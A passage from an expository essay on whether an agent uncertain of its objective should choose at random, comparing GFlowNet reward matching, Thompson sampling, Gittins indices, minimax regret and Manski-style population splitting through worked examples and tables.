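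They then let the program propose 200 molecules at a time, scored them with a slower simulation and used the results to improve the predictor. Over several rounds, the GFlowNet found better molecules than MARS or random selection did.

These comparisons show that a varied batch is valuable, but not that it should be drawn at random. A program could instead choose the batch by comparing candidates with one another. Bengio and colleagues object that the computation needed to compare pairs grows at least with the square of the batch size. A batch of 100,000 molecules contains about five billion pairs. Independent random draws can provide variety without these comparisons, and the computation they need grows only in proportion to the number of draws.

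Their argument does not show that the chances should be proportional to the predicted score. Under that rule, two molecules with the same score have the same chance of being chosen, even if one prediction is much less certain than the other. Bengio and colleagues allow the reward to include the predictor's uncertainty, but the proportional rule does not itself add it.

### Reward matching in language models

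In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted GFlowNets to train language models on mathematics and programming. Their rule is a form of softmax choice, though they describe it as matching the distribution of rewards. An answer's target probability is proportional to its probability under the original model multiplied by exp(β × reward), with β = 15. They measure rewards in standard deviations within a group of eight answers. Before an adjustment for length, a reward one standard deviation higher multiplies an answer's odds by about 3.3 million.

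The target distribution gives wrong answers almost no probability. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, all the right answers tie, and the original model's probabilities determine the odds among them. Choosing at random among tied answers is consistent with the Bayesian argument.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, while two standard reward-maximising methods, PPO and GRPO, averaged 43.3% and 38.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. On one benchmark, however, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. These figures are the average accuracy of 16 answers, not the success rate of the best one. Zhu and colleagues therefore seem to have found a better way to train a model, which is a different benefit from offering a user several answers to choose from.

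It is also doubtful that matching the rewards caused the improvement. FlowRL uses a small extra network to estimate the total by which exponentials are divided to give probabilities. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced this estimate with random noise, and average accuracy on the smaller model rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. When they gave FlowRL an artificial target with three separate peaks, it spread its samples almost evenly and missed the peaks. FlowRL's training also broke down on two larger models.

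Liu and colleagues instead calculated the total from the group of answers that training already produces. Their version reached 40.9% on the 7-billion-parameter model. When a language model rated the variety of the solutions from 1 to 5, their version scored 3.9, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL and 1.2 for GRPO. On a 235-billion-parameter model, it was only about one percentage point more accurate than GRPO, although GRPO trained for roughly three times as many steps.

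Some of the improvement came from limiting the effect of extreme answers during training. Without that limit, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.0%. The exact target probabilities seem to have mattered less. Liu and colleagues tried values of β from 1 to 15, which imply very different odds between good and bad answers, and accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2%. If the benefit depended on choosing answers with exactly the right probabilities, accuracy should have varied more.

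In other applications, the proportions are the goal. *MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta, describes how to train a model so that some feature of its answers follows a distribution chosen in advance, for uses such as generating artificial data. Someone who wants half of a set of invented patients to be women is not unsure of the objective. Independent draws will come close to that proportion in a large set, but a program that keeps count can match it exactly.

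## Trying options in order to learn the objective

An agent that remembers its results has another reason to vary its choices. The option that looks best today may not be the best one, and the agent can find this out only by sometimes trying the others. Doing so may bring less reward now, but what the agent learns can improve every later choice.

Thompson sampling is the oldest random rule for such problems. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, was interested in how to plan research when people must act before they can collect more data. For example, a doctor with two new treatments has to treat the next patient on the evidence of the few treated so far. Thompson's idea was to give each treatment with the probability that it is the better one. The doctor can do this in four steps:

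1. Hold a probability distribution over the possible success rates of each treatment.
2. Draw one success rate for each treatment from that distribution.
3. Give the treatment whose drawn rate is higher, as if the drawn rates were the true ones.
4. Observe the result, update the distribution by Bayes' rule, and return to step 2 for the next patient.

Suppose the doctor starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for both treatments, and treatment A then cures its first patient. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possible rate *x* by the chance that a treatment with that rate would have cured the patient, which is *x* itself. The density of A's success rate therefore becomes 2*x*, while B's is still uniform. If A's rate is *x*, B's rate is lower with probability *x*, so the probability that A is better is

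∫₀¹ *x* · 2*x* d*x* = 2/3.

The doctor might draw 0.55 for A and 0.70 for B, and so give the next patient B. Over many such draws, the number for A is higher two thirds of the time.

Choosing at random is a mistake if only the next patient matters. A has an expected success rate of 67% and B of 50%, so the next patient has a 61% chance of being cured under the random rule, compared with 67% if the doctor simply chooses A. The doctor gives up about six percentage points to learn something that may help later patients. A's chance of being chosen rises to 5/6 if the next patient receives B and is not cured, and falls to 1/2 if the next patient receives A and is not cured.

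### Why uncertain options get more trials

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000 and the third twice in five. The second and third have both succeeded 40% of the time, but the second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third could still be better. Thompson sampling chooses the first option about 82% of the time, the second about 0% and the third about 18%. If the third option kept succeeding 40% of the time, its chance of being chosen would fall to about 4% after 20 tries and 0.3% after 50.

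An agent that always takes the option with the best expected result may never find the best one. Suppose three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the agent at first expects 50% from each. If it starts with the worst option and succeeds twice, it now expects 75% from that option. Further tries bring the estimate down towards 70%, but that is still more than the 50% it expects from the others, so it will probably never try them. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, Russo and colleagues found that this agent did not always settle on the best option, whereas Thompson sampling learned to choose it.

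### How much Thompson sampling can lose

Researchers usually judge a learning rule by its total regret, which is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the best option's average reward and the chosen option's average reward. An agent stuck on a worse option adds the same amount to its regret in every round, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Thompson sampling does much better in the long run. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) proved that with two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, its regret after T rounds is at most a constant times

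(ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³.

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, then proved a sharper result for any number of options. For any small ε, the regret is at most

(1 + ε) Σ Δ*ᵢ* ln T / d(μ*ᵢ*, μ₁)

plus a term that does not grow with T. Here μ₁ is the average reward of the best option, Δ*ᵢ* is how far option *i* falls short of it, and d measures how easily results from option *i* can be told apart from results from the best one. Lai and Robbins had already shown that, in essence, no rule can have a lower growth rate on all such problems. With success rates of 60% and 40%, the growing part comes to about 23 lost successes in 10,000 rounds and 34 in a million. An agent stuck on the worse option would lose 200,000 in a million.

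This bound is weak when two options are almost equally good, because telling them apart takes a long time. Agrawal and Goyal proved a second bound, proportional to √(NT ln T) for N options, that does not depend on the size of the gaps. Both bounds assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that each option's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that the agent sees each reward immediately.

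Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, instead averaged the regret over the problems the agent thinks possible, weighted by the probabilities it assigns them. With K options and *n* rounds, this average is at most 14√(*n*K), whatever the agent's initial beliefs. The bound holds even if the agent believes that a result from one option is informative about another. However, the average is a fair guide only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. The bound is also uninformative for short problems. With two options, it exceeds the largest possible regret until round 392. After a million rounds, it guarantees an average regret of at most 0.02 per round.

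### The best plan needs no coin

These results compare Thompson sampling with an agent that knew the best option from the start. They show that Thompson sampling learns quickly, but not that a learner should randomise.

Icard illustrates the Bayesian reply with a diner who is deciding when to try new dishes at a restaurant. If the diner could foresee every sequence of orders and how each might turn out, they should follow the plan with the highest expected total enjoyment. This plan specifies what to order after every possible history, so it can include new dishes wherever that raises expected total enjoyment. The plan need not involve chance, by the Bayesian argument against randomising.

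In the 1970s John Gittins found the best plan for an important class of problems. The mathematician Peter Whittle recalled a colleague's response to the news, which was that the problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved". Gittins's solution gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index. To find it, imagine that the agent could either try the option or take a fixed payment every round, and could switch to the payment later if the option disappointed. The index is the payment at which the agent would not mind which it did first. Equivalently, it is

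the largest value of E[discounted reward before stopping] / E[discounted time before stopping],

over all rules for when to stop trying the option. The best plan is always to choose the option with the highest index.

Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, applies this to two drugs, counting each patient's cure as worth 10% less than the previous one's. The first drug has worked in two of five trials and the second in six of 13, so their expected success rates are about 43% and 47%. The best plan is to give the next patient the first drug, rather than choose at random, because that drug has had fewer trials and there is more to learn about it.

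The index also covers problems in which the agent pays for information. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe an agent who has an open box containing 10 and two closed ones, each of which costs 1 to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. The agent can keep the contents of only one box. A closed box's index is the amount *G* at which opening it would just pay for itself:

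- For box 1, 1/2 × (14 − *G*) = 1, so *G* = 12.
- For box 2, 1/5 × (18 − *G*) = 1, so *G* = 13.

The agent should therefore open box 2 first, then box 1 if box 2 is empty. This plan is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for opening them in the other order and 10 for opening neither. Tossing a coin to decide which to open first would be worth 11.35.

### The best plan is usually too hard to find

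Gittins's theorem for repeated choices requires that results from one option give no information about the others, that options change only when the agent chooses them, and that the agent discounts each successive round by the same factor. Scully and Terenin quote the mathematician Tor Lattimore, who calls this setting the "miraculous case".

Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, warn that finding the best way to learn generally takes a prohibitive amount of computation. A complete plan has to specify a choice after every possible history of choices and results. With two options that each have two possible results, there are about a trillion histories after 20 rounds. In simple problems the agent can summarise a history by counting each option's successes and failures, but in others the order matters too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore presents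 Thompson sampling, which it also calls "probability matching", as a common approximation to the full Bayesian solution.

Thompson sampling needs little computation, which is a good reason to use it, but some rules that involve no chance also learn well with little computation. An upper-confidence-bound rule, for instance, calculates the highest average reward that each option could plausibly have, and chooses the option with the highest value. It too keeps trying uncertain options and drops them as the evidence against them grows. Russo and colleagues compared the two in a simulated system that recommended ten items at a time from a list of 50. Thompson sampling had a total regret of 183. The confidence-bound rule had 711 in its standard form, but 160 once they had tuned how optimistic it was. In a larger version with 1,000 items, 100 recommendations at a time and less accurate starting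 beliefs, Thompson sampling had a regret of 82, and no setting of the other rule did better than 102. Non-random rules can therefore match Thompson sampling, but its practical advantage is that it works well without tuning.

Another alternative, information-directed sampling, weighs each option's expected loss against the information it is expected to provide. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), it often has less regret than Thompson sampling. It may still choose at random, but it never needs to randomise between more than two options, and the probability of choosing an option need not match the probability that it is best.

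Randomness may help more directly when results arrive late. Agrawal and Goyal report that Thompson sampling handled delays better than other methods in experiments, and suggest that a random rule is less likely to repeat an early mistake before the results come in. A non-random rule could also avoid repeating mistakes by rotating among the promising options, but someone would have to design the rotation.

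### When the employer gives a verdict

Suppose the gardener plants one bed each season, and the employer then says how much that bed was worth to them. Gittins's theorem does not apply, because a verdict on bed A also shows what bed B would be worth. Uncertainty about an objective usually has this feature, since a single objective determines the value of every option. But the gardener's problem is small enough to solve directly. After one verdict on bed A or bed B, the gardener knows what the employer wants and can plant a bed worth 10 in every later season. The gardener learns nothing from a verdict on bed C, which is worth 7 either way.

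| Plan | Total over 1 season | Over 2 seasons | Over 10 seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed C every season | 7 | 14 | 70 |
| Bed A first, then the employer's favourite | 6 | 16 | 96 |
| Thompson sampling, with verdicts | 5.2 | 15.2 | 95.2 |
| Thompson sampling, without verdicts | 5.2 | 10.4 | 52 |

Thompson sampling never plants bed C, because bed C is not the best bed under either objective. That is a disadvantage in a single season, but over two or more seasons with verdicts, planting bed C would be a mistake, and Thompson sampling falls only 0.8 short of the best plan. This shortfall comes from the first season, when it sometimes plants bed B. The gardener learns no more from bed B than from bed A, and bed B is worth less on average.

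Verdicts are seldom so clear. Bubeck and Liu studied a similar problem with noisy results, in which the agent knows the values of two options but not which option has which value. Thompson sampling then chooses each option with probability equal to the agent's current credence that it is the better one. They proved that if the agent tries each option once before using Thompson sampling, its total regret is at most Δ + 578/Δ, however long it continues, where Δ is the difference between the two values. If the gardener had only beds A and B, and each verdict were off by about one point, the total regret would never exceed 68. This is the clearest case in which choosing in proportion to one's credences in the objectives works well over time, although the result does not show that it does better than the best non-random plan.

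### Asking instead of trying

The gardener might be able to write to the employer before planting anything. If the employer's answer is reliable, every season is worth 10 points. For a single season, asking is worth up to 3 points, the difference between 10 and bed C's 7. For two or more seasons, it is worth up to 4, because planting bed A first loses 4 points on average compared with knowing the answer.

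Asking becomes more valuable as the number of candidate objectives grows. Russo and colleagues give an example in which one of *k* ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, while a special action gives no more than 1/2 but reveals which ordinary action is the right one. Thompson sampling never takes the special action, because that action is certain not to be the best, so it tries the ordinary actions one by one. With 100 ordinary actions, it fails 49.5 times on average before it succeeds, losing 1 each time, whereas an agent that starts with the special action loses less than 1 in total. A gardener using Thompson sampling would likewise never choose to spend the season finding out what the employer wants, even if that were one of the options.

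Trying options is useful only when the choice affects what the agent learns. If the employer will return after the first season and say what they want, the gardener has no reason to experiment. The best plan is to plant bed C first and the employer's favourite afterwards, for a total of 97 over ten seasons.

### Results are not always evidence about the objective

Without verdicts, the gardener's credences never change, and each season Thompson sampling falls further behind always choosing bed C. Watching the beds grow does not help, because a good crop of vegetables shows that the soil is good but not that the employer wanted vegetables.

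The doctor does not face this difficulty, because everyone agrees that the aim is a cure and can see whether the patient is cured. Alice, who wondered whether she had a duty to give away her £20, does face it. If she donated the money one month and spent it on a meal the next, she could learn exactly how many children the nets protected and how much she enjoyed the meal, but not how strong her obligations to strangers are. She might change her mind through reflection or argument, but she could do that without spending the money. An agent that learns from a proxy has a related problem. It can find out by trial which actions score well on the proxy, but it learns about the real aim only as far as the two are connected.

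Even good feedback is useful only if the agent has time to act on it. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a slot machine with many levers while waiting for friends. If the gambler expects to play fewer times than there are levers, staying with a good lever is better than continuing to look for the best one.

The agent may also have to pursue one objective for a while before it gets any feedback. In another of their examples, the only reward lies at one end of a long corridor, and the agent starts in the middle without knowing which end. If it picks an end at random and walks all the way, it learns where the reward is on its first trip. If it picks again at every step, it mostly wanders back and forth. When each end is ten steps away and each trip lasts ten steps, it reaches an end on only one trip in 512.

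### An "optimal" random policy

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) uses the phrase "optimal stochastic policy under preference uncertainty" as a definition, not as the conclusion of a proof that an agent unsure of its preferences should choose at random. The paper studies planning problems in which each action affects the situations that follow. Tolpin gives every non-random policy a weight of exp(J), where J is its expected total reward, then divides by the sum of the weights to get probabilities, which he calls a posterior over policies. The probability of an action in a given situation is the total probability of the policies that take it there.

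For a single choice, this is softmax choice with β = 1, which depends only on each bed's expected utility and not on how unsure the gardener is of the objective. The "preference uncertainty" therefore comes from Tolpin's decision to read a small difference in reward as a weak preference, not from credences in rival objectives.

Tolpin's rule differs from softmax choice when a situation can recur. In one of Tolpin's examples, action 2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while action 1 gives no reward and has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the start. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy has a 55% chance of taking action 2 on each visit. Under Tolpin's rule the chance is 73%, because the rule compares whole policies, and a policy that takes action 1 takes it again on every return. An agent that draws one of these policies and keeps to it gets an average reward of 0.73, but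 always taking action 2 gives a reward of 1.

Tolpin does not claim that the new method improves expected return, and notes that these problems have an optimal policy that is not random. In tests on blackjack, the best policy lost 0.06 per game on average, while the new method lost 0.19. Multiplying the rewards by 100, which makes the target policy much less random, reduced the new method's loss to 0.12.

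In a driving problem with flat tyres, by contrast, dividing the rewards by five raised the average return on the easiest version from −0.80 to 1.07. The return rose because the policy was hard to compute exactly. With exact calculation, shrinking the rewards can only lower the average return of the policies drawn, measured on the original scale.

Tolpin describes acting on the posterior as a structured form of Thompson sampling, since the agent draws a policy and follows it. But the agent already has a complete model of the rewards, and nothing it observes while acting changes the weights. It therefore tries inferior policies without learning anything about its preferences.

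## Randomising to limit regret

An agent that doubts its own objective may have no precise credences, or not trust the ones it has, but still want to limit how much it could lose by serving the wrong objective. In 1951 the statistician L. J. Savage proposed a rule for this, now called minimax regret. An option's regret under an objective is how far it falls short of the best available option under that objective. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across the candidate objectives is smallest. A lottery's regret is the average regret of the options in it, weighted by their probabilities.

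Suppose there are two options and two candidate objectives. Option A is right under objective 1, where choosing B would cost 30. Option B is right under objective 2, where choosing A would cost 10. If the agent chooses A with chance *q*, its expected regret is 30(1 − *q*) under objective 1 and 10*q* under objective 2. Raising *q* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

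30(1 − *q*) = 10*q*, which gives *q* = 30/(30 + 10) = 75%.

The worst expected regret is then 7.5, compared with 10 for always choosing A and 30 for always choosing B. In general, if the regret is *a* from wrongly choosing B and *b* from wrongly choosing A, the rule chooses A with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the worst expected regret is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This is less than both *a* and *b*, so the rule randomises whenever there are only two options and each could be better.

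The agent randomises to even out its regret across the possible objectives. Because it does not average over them, the Bayesian argument against randomising does not apply.

### The chances follow the stakes

If each option is worth nothing when it is wrong, then A is worth 30 when it is right and B is worth 10, and the rule chooses A three times as often as B. This is close to literal choice in proportion to reward. The rule also doesn't depend on where zero is set, because regret is a difference between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility under one objective leaves the regrets unchanged.

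The rule still needs a common scale for the objectives. With only beds A and B to choose from, the gardener would plant each with a 50% chance, since either mistake would lose 10 units of utility. If the gardener wrote the flower-lover's utilities on a scale ten times larger, the chance of planting flowers would rise to 91%.

The lottery's chances depend on what each option is worth if it is right, not on how likely it is to be right. Suppose the agent in the first example has a credence of 10% in objective 1. Always choosing B then has an average regret of 0.1 × 30 = 3, while the 75/25 lottery has a regret of 7.5 under either objective. The agent more than doubles its average regret to protect itself against an unlikely loss of 30. With a credence of one in a million, it would still choose A 75% of the time. Probability matters only when the agent decides which objectives to put on the list,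 and a far-fetched objective on that list can dominate the choice if its stakes are high.

### Dividing a population and tossing a coin

The economist Charles Manski has defended similar proportions for public policy. In *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (2005), he imagines a deadly new disease, x-pox, with two possible treatments. One saves everyone who takes it and the other saves nobody. There is a 30% chance that treatment *a* is the one that works and a 70% chance that it is treatment *b*, and there is no time to find out which.

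A planner who wants to maximise the expected number of survivors should give everyone *b*. But this carries a 30% risk that everyone dies. If the planner measures welfare by the logarithm of the survival rate, and gives *b* to a share *s* of the population, expected welfare is

0.7 log *s* + 0.3 log(1 − *s*),

which is highest at *s* = 0.7. The shares match the credences exactly. They also reduce expected survival from 70% to 58%, in return for the certainty that at least 30% survive. The match depends on the logarithm, however. Manski is not sure which measure of welfare to use, and also suggests −1/*s*², where *s* now stands for the survival rate. That measure would put 57% of people on treatment *b*.

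This policy divides the population between the treatments. If the planner instead tossed one weighted coin and gave everyone the same treatment, there would be a 58% chance that everyone survived and a 42% chance that everyone died. Giving everyone *b* is better than tossing the coin on any measure of welfare that increases with the number of survivors. Manski makes the same distinction between his rules, which fix the share of people who get each treatment, and a mixed strategy, which would leave the shares to chance. Under his rules, chance decides only which people get which treatment, because the planner cannot tell them apart. Dividing the population is therefore a compromise, like bed C.

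A planner who follows minimax regret also divides people between the options. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, describes a school district whose pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average in the four years after middle school. A new summer programme could change that average to anything between 0 and 4, a gain of up to 1.3 years or a loss of up to 2.7. To minimise the largest possible regret, the district should give the programme to 1.3/(1.3 + 2.7) = 32.5% of pupils. That regret is then about 0.88 years per pupil, compared with 1.3 if nobody gets the programme. As results come in, the range narrows and the district recalculates the share, which in Manski's example rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100% over four years.

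Dividing people in this way has an ethical drawback. Every pupil has the same chance of a place, but some get one and others do not. Manski replies that societies already accept such unequal treatment in jury service and draft lotteries. Some policies cannot be divided. A government could set different emissions rules for different households, but they would all live with the same climate.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, restates the argument that, for planners who have no credible probabilities, a policy with a small maximum regret is attractive because it is close to the best one whatever the truth is. He also compares a health agency, which can give different doses to different people, with a clinician who has one patient and must choose one dose. His model does not include the option of choosing the clinician's dose by lottery, and the minimax-regret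 choice is sometimes a dose that the trial did not test.

If welfare is the average outcome, regret is calculated the same way for dividing a population between two options as for tossing a coin for one person. In the first example, giving A to 75% of a large population has a regret of at most 7.5 per person, and giving one person a 75% chance of A has an expected regret of at most 7.5. But the population actually loses 7.5 per person, while the single person loses nothing if the coin picks the better option and 10 or 30 if it doesn't. An agent with one indivisible choice, such as whether to build a bridge, is in the same position as the clinician treating one person.

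### Squared regret and exact matching

An agent with credences can limit large regrets in a less extreme way, by minimising the average of its squared regret. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be its credences in the two objectives. Its expected regret from choosing A with chance *q* is *a*(1 − *q*) under objective 1 and *bq* under objective 2, so it minimises

*c*₁*a*²(1 − *q*)² + *c*₂*b*²*q*².

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *c*₁*a*²(1 − *q*) = *c*₂*b*²*q*, and therefore

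*q* = *c*₁*a*² / (*c*₁*a*² + *c*₂*b*²).

If the stakes *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and *q* = *c*₁, so the agent chooses each option with the probability that it is right. The gardener with only beds A and B would plant vegetables 60% of the time and flowers 40%.

With unequal stakes, the chances depend on both the stakes and the credences. The table shows the chance of A when the stakes are 30 and 10.

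| Credence in objective 1 | Maximising | Minimax regret | Squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | Any chance | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% | 75% | 99% |

*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) derives this kind of rule for a planner who must decide what share of a large population to treat after seeing trial results. If the treatment is known to help or harm by the same amount, the best share equals the probability, given those results, that it helps. This is Thompson's rule, but the planner chooses only once, so the argument doesn't depend on the benefits of learning. If many effect sizes are possible, the best share is that probability adjusted to give larger effects more weight. With ordinary regret, the planner treats everyone or no one, unless the two options tie.

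They also worked out what a planner should do without any prior probabilities, if the aim is to make the worst possible average squared regret as small as possible. Suppose the estimated benefit of the treatment is *t* standard errors above zero, and that the estimate follows a bell curve around the true benefit. The share to treat is then

exp(2.46*t*) / (1 + exp(2.46*t*)).

This is softmax choice with a specific value of β, which does not follow from Luce's axiom or Pitis's theorem. β is about 2.46 divided by the standard error, so it rises as the evidence improves. The formula also gives the probability that the treatment helps, for a planner who initially thought its effect was equally likely to be a benefit or a harm of 1.23 standard errors.

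Kitagawa and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this rule with a trial that has 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and no treatment as 0. A planner who goes by the average outcome treats everyone, but would treat no one if one success had been a failure. Their rule treats 54% of people in the first case and 46% in the second.

The steadier rule loses more on average, but its regret varies less. In another of their examples, the true benefit is 1 and the estimate has a standard error of 1. Following the average gives a mean regret of 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The steadier rule gives a mean regret of 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

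### Before or after the coin lands

All these calculations average a lottery's regret over the coin's possible results before comparing or squaring it. This makes sense for a divided population, because the average is what actually happens, but it is harder to defend for a single toss.

Suppose the agent in the first example tosses its 75/25 coin and the coin picks B. The agent now faces a possible regret of 30, and by its own standard it should toss again or switch to A. Zollman raised the same objection to other reasons for preferring a coin toss. If the agent instead considers the worst regret that could remain after the toss, that regret is 30 if it tosses and 10 if it always chooses A, so it has no reason to toss.

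Exact matching disappears in the same way. If the agent squares the regret it will actually have, its average squared regret is

*c*₁*a*²(1 − *q*) + *c*₂*b*²*q*.

This is a straight line in *q*, so one of the two options is always at least as good as any lottery between them. For the gardener with beds A and B, a 60/40 coin scores 24 if we average over the coin before squaring and 48 if we square first. Always planting bed A scores 40 either way. So the coin is better than bed A only if we average first, even though the possible results and their probabilities are the same under both methods.

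Someone who would be just as upset by a certain loss of 5 as by a 50% chance of losing 10 has a reason to average regret before squaring it. But anyone who squares regret because large losses are disproportionately bad should care about the loss that actually occurs, and so should square before averaging.

An agent could also judge a lottery by a particular quantile of its outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023) consider such decision makers in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*. Their examples include a doctor with one patient and a traveller choosing a hotel from its ratings. In the 75/25 lottery, the median result is the result of choosing A, so randomising leaves the worst regret at 10, the same as always choosing A.

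Guggenberger and colleagues prove that the minimax-regret rule does not depend on the trial data when a decision maker compares a new treatment with one whose quantile is already known. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the decision maker should never use the new treatment if the known quantile is above one half, and can always use it if the quantile is below one half. When the quantile is exactly one half, or when both treatments are unfamiliar and the trial tests both, every rule has the same maximum regret, including tossing a coin.

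### Why the power should be two

Exact matching also depends on squaring regret, as opposed to raising it to some other power. With equal stakes and a power *r* greater than 1, the same derivation gives odds of

*q*/(1 − *q*) = (*c*₁/*c*₂)^(1/(*r* − 1)).

| Power of regret | Gardener's chance of bed A, with beds A and B only |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 69% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 10 | 51% |

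A power of 1 gives ordinary maximising. As the power grows, the largest regret matters more, and the chances approach those of minimax regret. A power of 3 gives square-root chances, as for the forgetful robot.

The same formula applies to an agent that gives several independent answers and needs only one to be right, because the chance that *n* independent draws all miss is the *n*th power of the chance that one misses. When the stakes are equal, an agent that squares its expected regret therefore chooses as if it had two tries. This is a good policy for an agent that really has two tries and can't coordinate them, but the gardener has only one bed to plant. As with two tries, exact matching is generally limited to two options.

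Kitagawa and colleagues defend squaring regret because the average squared regret equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of regret. A planner who minimises average squared regret therefore avoids policies whose results depend heavily on chance in the trial. For the gardener, who has no trial, squaring instead penalises beds whose regret varies from one candidate objective to another. This is a reason to prefer some power above 1, but not a reason to prefer 2 in particular. In decision theory, Hayashi has given axioms for a family of such powers, under the name of regret aversion.

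Fairness is another reason to randomise. In *Leave No One Undermined*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2025) discuss a German mentoring programme that helped disadvantaged teenagers but harmed the job prospects of better-off ones. They imagine a planner who cannot consider family background when offering places. Treating everyone has the lowest average regret, 0.12 on an index of job prospects, but the better-off group bears all of it. A planner who squares regret would treat 88% of the teenagers, and one who cubes it would treat 82%. Average regret rises to 0.14 and 0.15 respectively, but the two groups share it more evenly.

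The argument works because both groups of teenagers exist. The gardener has one employer, who wants either vegetables or flowers, so there is no second person to share the regret. The argument would apply more naturally to a gardener working for a couple who disagreed. Even then, it would support giving each of them part of the garden, and the choice of power would depend on how much the gardener disliked inequality.

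### When more data cannot settle the question

For some questions, even unlimited data would only narrow the answer to a range. Economists call this partial identification. Doubt about an objective is often like this, as it was for Alice and her £20.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a government that is considering a new policy and has estimates of its effects in other countries. The government assumes a limit on how much the effects can differ between similar countries. Let *k* be this limit for the home country and the country most similar to it. If *k* is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, a government that minimises its maximum regret does not randomise. It adopts the policy if a weighted sum of the estimates is positive.

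If *k* is larger, no rule of this simple kind minimises the worst regret, but infinitely many random rules do. One gives both options some chance whatever the data. Another randomises only when the most similar country's estimate falls within a middle range. In an example with *k* = 18.75, a standard error of 3.9 and an estimated benefit of 19, the policy would apply to about 91% of the population under the first rule and to everyone under the second.

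So even where minimax regret requires randomising, it doesn't determine the probabilities. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the second rule because, among a natural class of optimal rules, it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. In the same example, they found that its worst regret was lower than the first rule's for almost every possible effect in the most similar country. They add that a complicated non-random rule could perform nearly as well, though they consider such rules unattractive. For instance, a government could use a late decimal place of the estimate instead of flipping a coin.

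### What a third option changes

Regret is measured against the best available option, so adding an option can change how the others compare. Suppose the agent in the first example also has an option D, which is very good under objective 2 and terrible under objective 1.

| Option | Utility under objective 1 | Utility under objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| D | −70 | 30 |

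Without D, the lottery that minimises the worst regret gives A a 75% chance and B a 25% chance. When D is available, A falls short by 30 under objective 2, and B by 20. The best lottery then gives A a 25% chance and B a 75% chance, and its worst regret is 22.5. Adding D reverses the odds between A and B even though D has no chance of being chosen.

This also violates IIA, and the violation is harder to excuse than the one in Thompson sampling. A new option in Thompson sampling made an existing one less likely to be chosen because the new one was sometimes better, and the agent then chose it. With minimax regret, the agent changes its odds because of D, which it will not take and which is no evidence about which objective is right. D may show how much is at stake under objective 2, but imagining D would show that too, and minimax regret ignores options that are only imagined.

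A third treatment can also make randomising unnecessary. Manski gives an example in which a new treatment has the same average result as the best division between two existing treatments in every possible case, so giving everyone the new treatment is as good as dividing them. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, proved more generally that, with three or more treatments, the minimax regret choice may be to give everyone the same one, even if no treatment is at least as good as another in every case.

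For the gardener, bed C is better than a coin toss between beds A and B. It is worth 7 whichever objective is right, so its regret is always 3, while the best lottery over beds A and B has a worst expected regret of 5. No lottery that includes bed C does better than simply planting it. Bed C also has a lower squared regret, 9 compared with 24 for exact matching, and its score is the same before and after any coin lands. A coin toss between all vegetables and all flowers would have a lower worst expected regret only if a mixed bed were worth less than 5 to the employer.

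## Guarding against the worst possible objective

Maximin ranks policies by their expected utility under the objective least favourable to each. Unlike minimax regret, it does not compare each choice with the best one available. For a gardener with only beds A and B, the top-ranked policy is to flip a fair coin, which guarantees an expected 5, while either bed alone guarantees nothing.

Maximin and minimax regret can give opposite odds. Suppose option A is worth 30 under objective 1 and nothing under objective 2, while option B is worth 10 under objective 2 and nothing under objective 1. If the agent chooses A with probability *q*, its expected utility is 30*q* under objective 1 and 10(1 − *q*) under objective 2. Maximin maximizes the smaller of these, which is largest when the two are equal. This gives *q* = 25% and guarantees an expected utility of 7.5. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses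 A 75% of the time. Maximin makes the more valuable option less likely because a small chance of 30 is enough to reach the guarantee. When each option serves only one objective, the maximin probabilities are inversely proportional to the rewards.

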